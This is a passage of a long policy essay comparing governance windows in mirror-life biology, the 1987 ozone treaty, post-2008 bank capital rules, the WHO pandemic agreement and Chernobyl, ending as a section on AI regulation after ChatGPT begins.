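Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and uses mostly right-handed sugars. A mirror-image bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, though chemists have made mirror versions of some components.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. They published a 299-page technical report with the warning. Several of them had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary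 bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria, but the scientists thought a robust one might still thrive outside the laboratory. They estimated that the ability to create one was at least a decade away.

The warnings about mirror life came at an earlier stage of research than Asilomar, since biologists had already made recombinant organisms by 1975. Researchers continued the discussion at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers issued their own warning in 2026, and another international conference took place in Singapore on 28 September, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* on the Russian-language news site kz24.news. These meetings and warnings do not bind any laboratory. The estimate of when mirror life could be created has hardly changed, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror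 Life* (Glickstein, 2026) suggests ten to thirty years.

Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a stricter approach that RAND, an American research institute, proposed in 2026. The proposal would try to prevent anyone from making the first mirror organism, because containment might become impossible once the first experiment succeeds. RAND rejects adaptive rules for this purpose because there are few reliable early warnings. This departs from Asilomar, where rules could adapt because researchers could make the organisms and watch them.

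The danger may still prove smaller than feared, as it did with recombinant DNA. British government advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells, kz24.news reports. Neither idea can be tested on a mirror bacterium, because none exists. But a narrow ban would do much less harm than a mistake of the kind RAND describes, because the drugs that interest researchers require only mirror molecules, not living mirror cells.

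Mirror life has some of Asilomar's advantages. The people who raised the alarm include some who might have done the work, and no industry depends on mirror organisms. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating them is a very bad idea (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). But there is no equivalent of the NIH. The materials and skills are spread around the world, some laboratories have said they want to build a mirror cell, and RAND thinks lasting prevention would require cooperation with China in particular. Proposals to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA are partly an attempt to find another point of control, since suppliers can refuse orders even when no funder can stop the work.

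The hardest practical question is at what stage of research, before anyone has made the finished organism, a ban should begin. Work on mirror proteins and synthetic cells has legitimate uses, but each advance could also bring a mirror bacterium closer. A funder could easily refuse to pay for a mirror cell that reproduces. But RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* finds no established mechanism for deciding which of the earlier steps to restrict and which only to monitor.

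## The ozone treaty of 1987 and its later tightening

When molecular biologists met at Asilomar in 1975, companies had no recombinant DNA products to protect. By contrast, manufacturers had sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for decades before anyone suspected them of harm. Manufacturers first used them in refrigerators because the alternatives were flammable or poisonous, and their use later spread to air conditioners and, above all, spray cans. By Collingridge's reasoning, control should by then have been slow and costly. Yet in September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC consumption, and from 1996 the treaty banned consumption in richer countries, except for essential uses.

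### From a hypothesis to a framework treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where they release chlorine. The chlorine would start a chain of reactions that destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Scientists had recently linked ozone loss to skin cancer. According to a 1971 estimate, a 1 per cent loss would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

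American shoppers reacted before their government did. Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that they soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, although an executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told the Senate that the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative". In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFC propellants in nonessential products, and aerosol production fell by nearly 95 per cent. The ban, which did not cover refrigerators or air conditioners, cost little because few people depended on spray cans.

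International talks made little progress for several years. Most European governments thought the evidence too weak to justify the expense and settled for voluntary codes. Britain exported CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, another of the largest producers. In 1982 members of the US delegation said they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known what they had since learned. A year later the United States changed course again and asked other countries to copy its ban, which would have cost American firms almost nothing but British firms a good deal. The talks were still deadlocked at the end of 1984.

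Governments did reach a more limited agreement, the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985, which committed them to take "appropriate measures" to protect people and the environment from ozone loss. It did not restrict any chemicals, but it let governments add protocols later that could.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. In 1986 a detailed review by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. DuPont supported an international freeze the same year.

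Serious negotiations on a protocol, hosted by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), began in December 1986. The United States wanted a 95 per cent cut and the European Community wanted a freeze. As late as July 1987, the title of UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987) still had the names of the chemicals in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. According to a footnote in the draft, UNEP's executive director had put in all the figures for the limits himself after informal meetings in Brussels at the end of June. Two months after the draft, more than sixty countries met in Montreal and agreed on a 50 per cent cut.

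### How the treaty works

The original text (*Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals that contain bromine. Each country had to hold its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. For halons, the treaty required only a freeze, starting in 1992. Once governments had ratified the treaty, the 50 per cent cut would take effect unless a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided to stop it.

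The limits apply to a weighted total. Each tonne counts in proportion to the ozone it is likely to destroy, so a tonne of CFC-115 counts as 0.6 and a tonne of halon-1301 as 10. A country can therefore begin with whichever CFC is cheapest to replace. The treaty then defines consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports

and uses this definition to put pressure on countries that stay out. Suppose a country may consume 80 weighted tonnes, makes 100 and exports 30. Its consumption is 70, which is within the limit. But from 1993 it could no longer subtract exports to countries outside the treaty. If the 30 tonnes went to one of those, its consumption would count as 100 and it would be in breach.

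Members also had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later to stop importing products that contained them. A non-member could escape these bans only by showing that it met the treaty's limits anyway. The treaty could not take effect until the countries that had ratified it accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption, so the import ban would cut off a producer outside the treaty from most of its possible customers. Every new member made staying out more expensive. Economists would recognise this as the kind of increasing return that entrenches a technology, though in this case it helped to displace one.

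Poorer countries had contributed little to ozone depletion and were just beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90 per cent of the world's CFCs. The treaty let developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay each step by ten years. It promised to "facilitate" aid for them but set up no fund. Neither India nor China appeared in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's March 1990 list of signatories and new members.

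The negotiators expected to revise the treaty's limits. The parties had to review them starting in 1990 and at least every four years after that, convening panels of scientific, environmental, technical and economic experts before each review. They could then adjust the cuts for any chemical already on the list. If they couldn't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting could decide, provided they represented at least half of the parties' consumption of the listed chemicals. The new limits took effect six months after the official notice went out and bound every member without ratification, including those that had voted against them. Adding a new chemical was slower because it required an amendment, which binds only the governments that accept it.

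### What the parties did with it

The parties used the adjustment procedure at the first opportunity. On 29 June 1990, in London, they brought the 50 per cent cut forward to 1995 and agreed to end CFC consumption by 2000. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's copy of the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), these changes took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later. In 1992 the parties tightened the schedule again.

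| Year agreed | CFC consumption down to half the 1986 level or less | CFC consumption at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | July 1998 | No date |
| 1990 | 1995 | 2000 |
| 1992 | 1994 (down to a quarter) | 1996 |

The final schedule required richer countries to give up CFCs two and a half years before the first treaty would have made them halve their use.

The London meeting also passed amendments that added other chemicals, changed the voting rule, and promised poorer countries extra money, which they received through a new Multilateral Fund. The amended text in PacLII's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) now requires an adjustment that goes to a vote to win a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, as well as two-thirds overall. Under the old rule, the largest consumers could have blocked a change that most countries wanted. The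 new rule gave poorer countries a collective veto, which probably made it easier for them to accept limits that others could tighten later. Every country has since joined the protocol.

### Why agreement became possible

Governments signed the Vienna Convention two months before they read about the ozone hole. The hole was a vivid focusing event that people often credit for the 1987 treaty, and Sunstein cites the view that it transformed the politics of the negotiations. But scientists had not yet settled its cause when the Montreal meeting opened, so the negotiators partly set it aside. NASA's Ozone Trends Panel did not name CFCs as the main cause until 1988.

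Judging by the projections behind the American position, the ozone hole also seems to have mattered less than its fame implies. Officials in Washington expected the whole ozone layer to thin slowly, by 15.7 per cent by 2050 without controls and by 1.9 per cent with an international agreement. They thought a 50 per cent cut in CFCs would be enough to keep losses small. If they had based their case on the 40 per cent already lost over Antarctica, they would probably have sought a deeper cut. The hole probably added urgency to a proposal already being defended on other grounds.

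Industry's change of position removed an obstacle to the treaty. American firms had started looking for substitutes under pressure from the 1970s rules, and by 1986 they had made real progress. CFCs were not especially profitable, and DuPont could expect to sell the replacements, as long as foreign competitors could not keep making CFCs. European officials suspected that the Americans had already developed substitutes in secret. But DuPont did not set the treaty's terms, since it had asked for a freeze and the treaty required a 50 per cent cut.

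Sunstein puts most weight on the United States' calculation of its own interests. In 1987 the Office of Management and Budget resisted deep cuts while the EPA wanted them, and a cost-benefit study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped to settle the argument. The EPA estimated, in 1985 dollars, that the limits would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion if other countries joined, or $1,373 billion if the United States applied them alone. These numbers depend on forecasts of skin cancer deaths up to the year 2165, and the EPA had reason to make the treaty look good. But even if the benefits of acting alone were overstated fiftyfold, they would still exceed the cost.

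This explains why Washington pushed so hard and had no temptation to cheat, but it doesn't explain the timing. The United States had also asked for international controls in 1983 and got nowhere. By 1987, the ozone hole had made the news, the scientific assessment was stronger, substitutes were closer, and the Vienna Convention had given diplomats a framework to negotiate in. These changes came within about two years, so nobody can separate their effects by looking at the order of events. They were also connected. DuPont presented its support for a freeze as a precaution after the hole had made the news.

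In Soifer's terms, the news from Antarctica and the weakening of industry resistance look like permissive conditions, which made a treaty possible. The American demand for steep cuts and UNEP's draft determined its terms. The European proposal for a simple freeze was a real alternative, and some of Reagan's officials preferred it.

### The world without a treaty

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) estimated what the treaty prevented. They used a model in which chemistry, sunlight and air movement affect one another, and assumed that without regulation the production of ozone-depleting chemicals would grow by 3 per cent a year. The simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065.

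Some of the damage was sudden. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stayed level until about 2053, then fell almost to zero by 2058. Changes in circulation had cooled the air there enough to set off the kind of reactions that now cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in northern mid-latitudes.

Part of this can be checked against observations. Chipperfield (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, ran one simulation with measured chlorine and bromine and another with 3 per cent growth, then compared both with satellite records. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* (2019) made a similar comparison for ultraviolet radiation at the ground. Its models suggested that without the treaty the UV index at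 mid-latitudes would have risen by about 20 per cent after the early 1990s and would roughly quadruple by 2100. Measured values had stayed nearly constant. The measurements came from 17 mostly clean-air sites, according to a later assessment, *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*. No comparable measurements exist from before the early 1990s, so the rise that probably took place in the 1980s has to be inferred from ozone records.

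These studies are good evidence that controlling the chemicals worked, but much weaker evidence that it was important to act in 1987. The simulation assumes that production grows by 3 per cent a year, reaching ten times its 1987 level by 2065, and that nobody responds to the loss of half the ozone layer. Real governments would almost certainly have responded. Several countries had restricted aerosols before there was any treaty, and many later cut further and faster than it required, though Sunstein notes that the treaty itself may have encouraged them.

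Neither Newman's simulation nor Chipperfield's compares the treaty of 1987 with a similar treaty signed in 1992 or 1995, which is the comparison needed to judge the window. Delay would have meant extra years of ozone loss, because some CFCs remain in the air for a century or more, as those who wanted deep cuts argued in 1987. But a ban in the mid-1990s could still have worked, since there would still have been only a few producers, and they would probably have had better substitutes. So the technical window was closing slowly, and there is no sign of a point around 1987 after which control would have failed.

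### A decisive moment or the start of a process

The 1987 treaty's cuts were modest, and the parties replaced its timetable within three years and again two years after that. If they had agreed only to a freeze, with the same panels and power to adjust, they might well have reached a complete phase-out anyway, perhaps a few years later. A fixed 50 per cent cut with no easy way to change it would have looked stronger than a freeze at the time, but the result would have been worse.

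The most lasting decision was therefore probably the procedural one. It resembles Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which Capoccia and Kelemen consider more important than the famous court rulings that followed it. Unlike the drafters of Article 177, the ozone negotiators knew what their clause was for. They wrote their ultimate aim of eliminating the chemicals into the preamble, and in 1987 the US Senate had voted 80 to 2 for a resolution calling for their virtual elimination. Participants recognized the opportunity but not how much would come of it. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it has.

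The first treaty also made the later ones easier. It required ministers to review new evidence on a set date, so campaigners no longer needed a scandal to get the subject discussed. It guaranteed a market for substitutes too, which changed what companies wanted. By 1990 Imperial Chemical Industries had seen the commercial opportunity, and the European Community, which had resisted cuts in 1987, was asking for a clear timetable for ending CFCs.

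One gap in the amended treaty is that it does not count chemicals that factories use up entirely as feedstock (raw material for other products), because officials expected this use to decline and very little to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study published in April 2026 which found that feedstock use had grown by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent of the feedstock was escaping, rather than the assumed 0.5 per cent. At that rate, the ozone layer over mid-latitudes would recover about seven years late, around 2073. The exemption is in the treaty's definition of production, so removing it would probably take an amendment and a new round of ratification.

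The Antarctic ozone hole still varies greatly in size with the weather. In 2026 it was the largest in a decade, according to two American government agencies cited in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Their scientists attributed this to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

### Why carbon dioxide has been harder

Governments copied part of the ozone design in their climate treaties. The Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 set out general aims and left binding limits for later, much as the Vienna Convention had. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the Framework Convention. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was supposed to supply the limits, but the United States, which produced between a fifth and a quarter of the world's greenhouse gases in the mid-2000s, refused to ratify it.

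Sunstein explains the contrast by comparing costs and benefits, as he does for Montreal. Prominent studies suggested that the United States would lose far more from Kyoto than it would gain, even if everyone complied. He doesn't say whether those studies were right, only that American politicians of both parties believed something like their conclusions. He also points out that Europe and the United States had swapped positions, so that the Europeans now urged action while the Americans asked to wait. That counts against any explanation based on a lasting national attitude to the environment.

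Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that cost-benefit analysis cannot be meaningfully applied to climate change. He also thought Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. The second objection is stronger, and it helps explain why the costs looked so different. CFCs had a limited number of uses, and the companies that made them could also make their replacements. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, vehicles, cement works and farms, and an oil company has no comparable reason to expect to sell the alternative.

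The treaty's trade rules would also be harder to copy for carbon dioxide. A customs officer can find out whether a refrigerator contains CFCs. The Montreal negotiators were much less sure about goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as electronics cleaned with them, and gave the parties five years to decide whether a ban was feasible. Nearly every manufactured product would raise the same difficulty for carbon dioxide, because making it emits gas that the product doesn't contain.

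Other differences came from the negotiators' choices. Montreal gave poorer countries later deadlines for each obligation, while Kyoto set no limits for China and others, which made it easy for American opponents to call Kyoto unfair. The order of events also differed. With ozone, the United States banned CFC aerosols at home before asking other countries to, and it settled its internal disagreements before the final meeting in 1987. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) argues that an American government usually fails when it tries to lead domestic policy through an international negotiation, and cites Kyoto as its example.

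The ozone treaty has nevertheless helped the climate a great deal, because most of the chemicals it controls also trap heat. *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate change*, a 2020 update from UNEP's expert panel, cites estimates that the treaty has prevented between a quarter and a third of the rise in global air temperature, depending on the period. In 2016 the parties added hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced many CFCs. These chemicals do little to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty's design was therefore easy to extend to greenhouse gases that chemical companies make on purpose, for a limited range of products, and know how to replace.

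## What the financial crisis and the pandemic produced

Governments agreed to the ozone treaty before ozone loss had noticeably harmed most people. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that such foresight is rare and that lasting international rules more often follow a disaster. They argue that rules for AI may well come the same way.

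Wilkinson and colleagues begin by claiming that binding global rules for AI are nearly impossible at present. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has no reason to accept limits by treaty. China could not agree to inspections that gave outsiders access to model weights, the confidential numbers that make up a trained AI system. Smaller powers worry about losing growth or access to the technology. Wilkinson and colleagues don't expect better summits or clearer principles to change this.

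A crisis might make an agreement easier to reach, for example if failing AI systems froze financial markets or an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target. Leaders would have to decide quickly, and opponents would find it harder to block an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the window of opportunity to be narrow. Governments and companies that had prepared would shape the rules imposed on the rest. The paper therefore recommends ready-made treaty texts, government AI safety institutes with formal emergency powers, technical means of shutting models down, and back channels between rival countries. It doesn't present crises as desirable, and it concedes that past ones have not reliably produced good rules.

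Kingdon made much the same point about Washington, where a proposal usually has to be ready before the problem that makes it attractive appears. Chatham House adds conditions for an effective response. Governments must see the event as a shared crisis and not as somebody else's accident. Somebody must hold authority that the others recognise, or the response will stall. Laws, forums or emergency procedures must already exist, because crises speed them up but rarely create them. Enough people must also have a reason to keep the reform after the shock has passed.

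### New capital rules for banks

The financial crisis of 2007–08 began with American mortgages and spread to banks in every major economy. Central banks and finance ministries first used emergency powers to lend, guarantee and bail out. When they turned to longer-term rules, they worked mostly through existing bodies. The G20 had brought together the finance ministers of large economies since 1999, and in November 2008 those countries' presidents and prime ministers began to meet as well. According to the G7 and G20 Research Groups, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the smaller G7 founded another body, the Financial Stability Forum, also in 1999.

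In April 2009 the G20 leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced the change in *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009). The board kept the forum's job of looking for weaknesses in the financial system. It admitted the rest of the G20, Spain and the European Commission, and its members promised to apply international standards and be reviewed by other members. It had no power to fine a bank or overrule a government. In November 2011 the G20 called for putting the board on "an enduring organisational basis", according to the board's own history.

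The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors had written international capital standards since the 1980s, drafted the new capital rules. A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners would lose before its depositors and lenders lost anything. The best kind is common equity, which comes from shareholders and retained profits. A broader category, Tier 1, also includes some other instruments. Supervisors compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which a safe government bond counts for less than a risky loan. The new minimums, part of the Basel III package, appeared in BIS's *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010).

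| Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Before | Basel III | Fully in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common equity | 2% | 4.5% | January 2015 |
| Tier 1 capital, including common equity | 4% | 6% | January 2015 |
| Total capital | 8% | 8% | No change |
| Extra buffer of common equity | None | 2.5% | January 2019 |

With the buffer, a bank needs common equity of 7 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank's assets of $1,000 billion come to $300 billion after risk weighting. The old rule required $6 billion of common equity and the new one requires $21 billion. A loss of 1 per cent of the bank's assets, or $10 billion, would wipe out the old minimum but use up less than half of the new one. The committee also tightened the definition of common equity, so the real increase was larger than these figures show.

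Risk weights can be wrong, so supervisors also agreed to test a leverage ratio that ignores them. It would require Tier 1 capital of at least 3 per cent of all assets, which is $30 billion for the bank in the example. The risk-weighted rules require only $25.5 billion, even with the buffer, so the leverage ratio would be the stricter requirement for that bank.

Supervisors agreed on these minimums two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, but the buffer did not fully apply for another eight years. They allowed this time so that banks could build up capital from profits without cutting back their lending. National authorities could have imposed a shorter timetable.

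The Basel Committee had members from only 27 countries and territories, whose authorities already regulated banks at home and could put the agreement into national law without waiting for a treaty. Chatham House also stresses that the crisis hit all the major economies at once and that experts understood how it had spread. It acknowledges that poorer countries suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules. Their absence may also have made agreement easier.

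### What the banks won back

Basel III was still incomplete in 2010. Regulators agreed on its last part in 2017, and the United States had not adopted that part by the beginning of December 2026. Roland (2026), in *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*, reports that regulators under President Biden proposed a version that would have raised capital requirements by 19 per cent, but dropped it after strong opposition. In March 2026 their successors proposed a reduction. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, put it at 4.8 per cent for the largest banks, 5.2 per cent for the next group and 7.8 per cent for smaller ones, according to American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

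The Fed's board approved the proposals by six votes to one. Michael Barr, who voted against, called the cuts "unnecessary and unwise" in a statement (Federal Reserve, 2026). He calculated that the proposals and an earlier loosening of the leverage rule would together reduce the Tier 1 requirements of the most globally important banks by 6 per cent, or $60 billion.

In September the Fed also changed its annual stress test, which estimates how much each large bank would lose in a severe downturn. From 2028 it will average a bank's last two results to set its capital buffer. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Fed expects little effect on total capital, but that Barr warned the test would lose credibility. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected the capital rules to be final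 by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). Banks were still asking for further changes, including to a planned charge on credit lines that they can cancel at any time. Regulators doubt that banks would cancel these lines in a panic, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026).

These cuts are small compared with the original increase. Cutting the international minimum of 7 per cent by 4.8 per cent would leave it at about 6.7 per cent, still more than three times the old figure. The OCC (2026), another American bank regulator, also expects capital to stay substantially above its pre-crisis level. Most of the reform has therefore survived for sixteen years.

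It is harder to say whether the loosening is a mistake. The Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) argues for it on the grounds that almost two decades have passed and some of the rules may need recalibrating. That could be right, but years without a banking collapse may mean either that the rules are too strict or that they are working. After Asilomar, biologists could test weakened bacteria in a laboratory before relaxing their rules, but regulators have no comparable test for a banking system.

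The banks' incentives probably matter more to which rules last. DuPont had a commercial reason to support the ozone treaty, but banks have no such reason to support capital requirements. They kept lobbying long after most voters had stopped thinking about the subject. Chatham House includes lasting incentives in its general conditions but omits them when it lists why the response to the financial crisis succeeded. The reasons it lists explain how the rules were adopted but give little indication of how long they will last.

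### A pandemic agreement that nobody can sign

COVID-19 did far more direct harm than the financial crisis. The official death toll is over 7 million, and Chatham House cites estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in January 2020. In March 2021 more than twenty national leaders called for a pandemic treaty, and that December WHO's members set up a body to negotiate one. The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2024. WHO's members adopted the legally binding agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025 (WHO).

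The members were able to adopt the agreement partly because they had put off the hardest question, which was what countries should get in return for sharing pathogens. When a country detects a new virus, scientists elsewhere need samples and genetic sequences to develop tests and vaccines. Poorer countries don't want to hand these over and then be the last to get the products. An annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing" is supposed to set the terms. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, quotes the main ones. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of their output of relevant products, at least 10 per cent as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. The annex still has to define "participating manufacturer".

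Richer countries want to let researchers use the genetic sequences anonymously. Laboratories could then start work without registering or signing anything, which matters in the first weeks of an outbreak. But nobody can require companies to share what they made from a sequence without knowing which companies used it. Poorer countries would then give up their data with no guarantee of receiving vaccines, as Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains. Negotiators have also disagreed about whether users must sign enforceable contracts with WHO.

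The annex was due in May 2026, but the members extended the deadline by a year. In September they were still discussing the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and some delegations saw no reason to rush with so much at stake, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network. The ninth round of talks opened on 2 November, during an Ebola epidemic in Congo (Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026)), and ended on 13 November without a finished text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports progress on both halves of the exchange and three more rounds planned for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027, more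 than seven years after the emergency began.

Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. The ozone negotiators had also left the difficult part for later, but governments could sign and ratify the Vienna Convention without a protocol. Poorer countries had good reason to want the pandemic agreement tied to its annex, since otherwise the annex might never have been agreed.

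In 2024, governments did agree to amend the International Health Regulations, WHO's existing rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks. Amendments to these regulations bind every member that doesn't reject them in time, so they don't need ratification. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments and says its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. The agreement on these amendments supports Chatham House's view that reform after a crisis is easier through existing institutions.

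The rest of Chatham House's explanation is less convincing. It attributes the failure of the global response to disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts, national self-interest and a WHO without enforcement powers. All of these probably did damage, but the Financial Stability Board has no enforcement powers either. The two negotiations also involved different obligations. Every country in the Basel Committee had to make its banks do roughly the same thing. The pandemic agreement requires poorer countries to give up samples at the start of an outbreak in return for products that companies, mostly in richer countries, may deliver months later. A better-prepared draft would not have removed that conflict.

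### Chernobyl and the two conventions of 1986

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish instruments had picked up the fallout two days later. On 26 September, five months after the accident, governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires a country to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders. The other sets out how countries can request and offer help. Chatham House credits the disaster with breaking a Cold War deadlock, and partly credits the agency for providing somewhere to negotiate. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects shortly before the accident, which gave the negotiators a starting point.

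Governments agreed on the conventions quickly partly because the conventions didn't require them to change or close any reactor or admit inspectors. They didn't agree on a convention about the safety of the plants themselves until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. In the window after Chernobyl, governments promised to report accidents but did not accept international control over how they ran their reactors.

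### How often disasters change policy

Two famous cases can't show how often disasters lead to reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covers floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards in 85 countries, whether or not reform followed. Under a United Nations framework, governments had rated their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk, such as early warning. Nohrstedt and colleagues compared the disasters of 2007–2011 with the change in these ratings between that period and 2011–2015. They measured each country's disasters against its own long-term average, because a flood that is routine in one country may be extraordinary in another.

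Nohrstedt and colleagues found no link between disasters and better policy, whether they measured disasters by number of events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. The weak relationship they did see was slightly negative. Chile and Japan both suffered losses far above their averages. Chile's policy rating rose by 0.85, the second-largest improvement in the study, while Japan's did not change, even after the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident of 2011. Nohrstedt thinks the politics that follow a disaster explain the differences, and says in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021) that neither a country's level of development nor the type of disaster accounts for them.

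About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement over the period, whether or not they had been hit hard, so examples can easily mislead. Even if disasters make no difference, someone who picks twenty badly hit countries should find about fifteen that improved afterwards, and could write a persuasive case study of each.

The study is only a partial test of the Chatham House thesis. Governments rated themselves, and the ratings miss some reforms. For example, an unchanged average hides the new nuclear regulator that Japan set up in 2012. Many of the disasters were moderate in size, and none was a worldwide shock like those of 2008 or 2020. Very large crises may still change international rules, even though ordinary disasters rarely change national ones. But there have been too few such crises to estimate reliably how often they do.

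### Objections to relying on a crisis

Chatham House chose its cases for variety and included one it treats as a failure, COVID-19. Its third case is WannaCry, a malicious program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in 2017. The attack cost Britain's health service £92 million and led to a more centralised British response to cyber attacks, but it produced hardly any international rules. The three cases are a reasonable source of hypotheses, but Chatham House drew its conditions from the same cases that the conditions are meant to explain. An analyst could test the conditions properly by applying them to other crises before looking up what happened.

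Rules written in a crisis may also be bad ones. Nohrstedt and colleagues describe how the pressure to "do something" can push politicians into hasty or disproportionate measures to show determination. A ready-made treaty would reduce the need to improvise, but its drafters would have to guess what kind of crisis was coming, and ministers in a hurry might adopt the text even if the actual failure had another cause. This was less of a risk for Basel III because regulators wrote it after the crash and had two years to study what had gone wrong.

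The most serious objection to reform through crisis is that some harms allow no second attempt. Banks could raise more capital after 2008, and health ministries could prepare for another virus after 2020, because the institutions and most of the people were still there. Wilkinson and colleagues include loss of control over an AI system among their possible crises. If that happened on a large enough scale, there might be nobody in a position to negotiate afterwards. Reform through crisis requires a disaster bad enough to move governments but mild enough to recover from, and nobody can ensure that the first one will be like that. RAND uses similar reasoning to argue for stopping mirror bacteria before anyone makes them.

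Wilkinson and colleagues can fairly reply that they recommend preparing for a crisis, not waiting for one, and that shutdown procedures and trained inspectors would also help prevent one. But a crisis opens only a policy window. After 2008 the technical window was still open, because a regulator can order a licensed bank to hold more capital at almost any time. A treaty signed after an AI crisis could restrict new models, but it could not recall weights that people had already copied.

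## AI regulation after ChatGPT, 2022–2024

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people tried it within weeks. It was an unusual focusing event because it showed people what the technology could do without doing much visible harm. Campaigners for AI rules had no disaster to point to in 2023, but groups that had worried about advanced AI for years saw a policy window and rushed to use it. By the end of 2024, the US president had issued an executive order on AI, governments had signed an international declaration, the European Union had passed a law, and several countries had set up government AI institutes. California's legislature also passed a bill, but the governor vetoed it.

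### A call to pause

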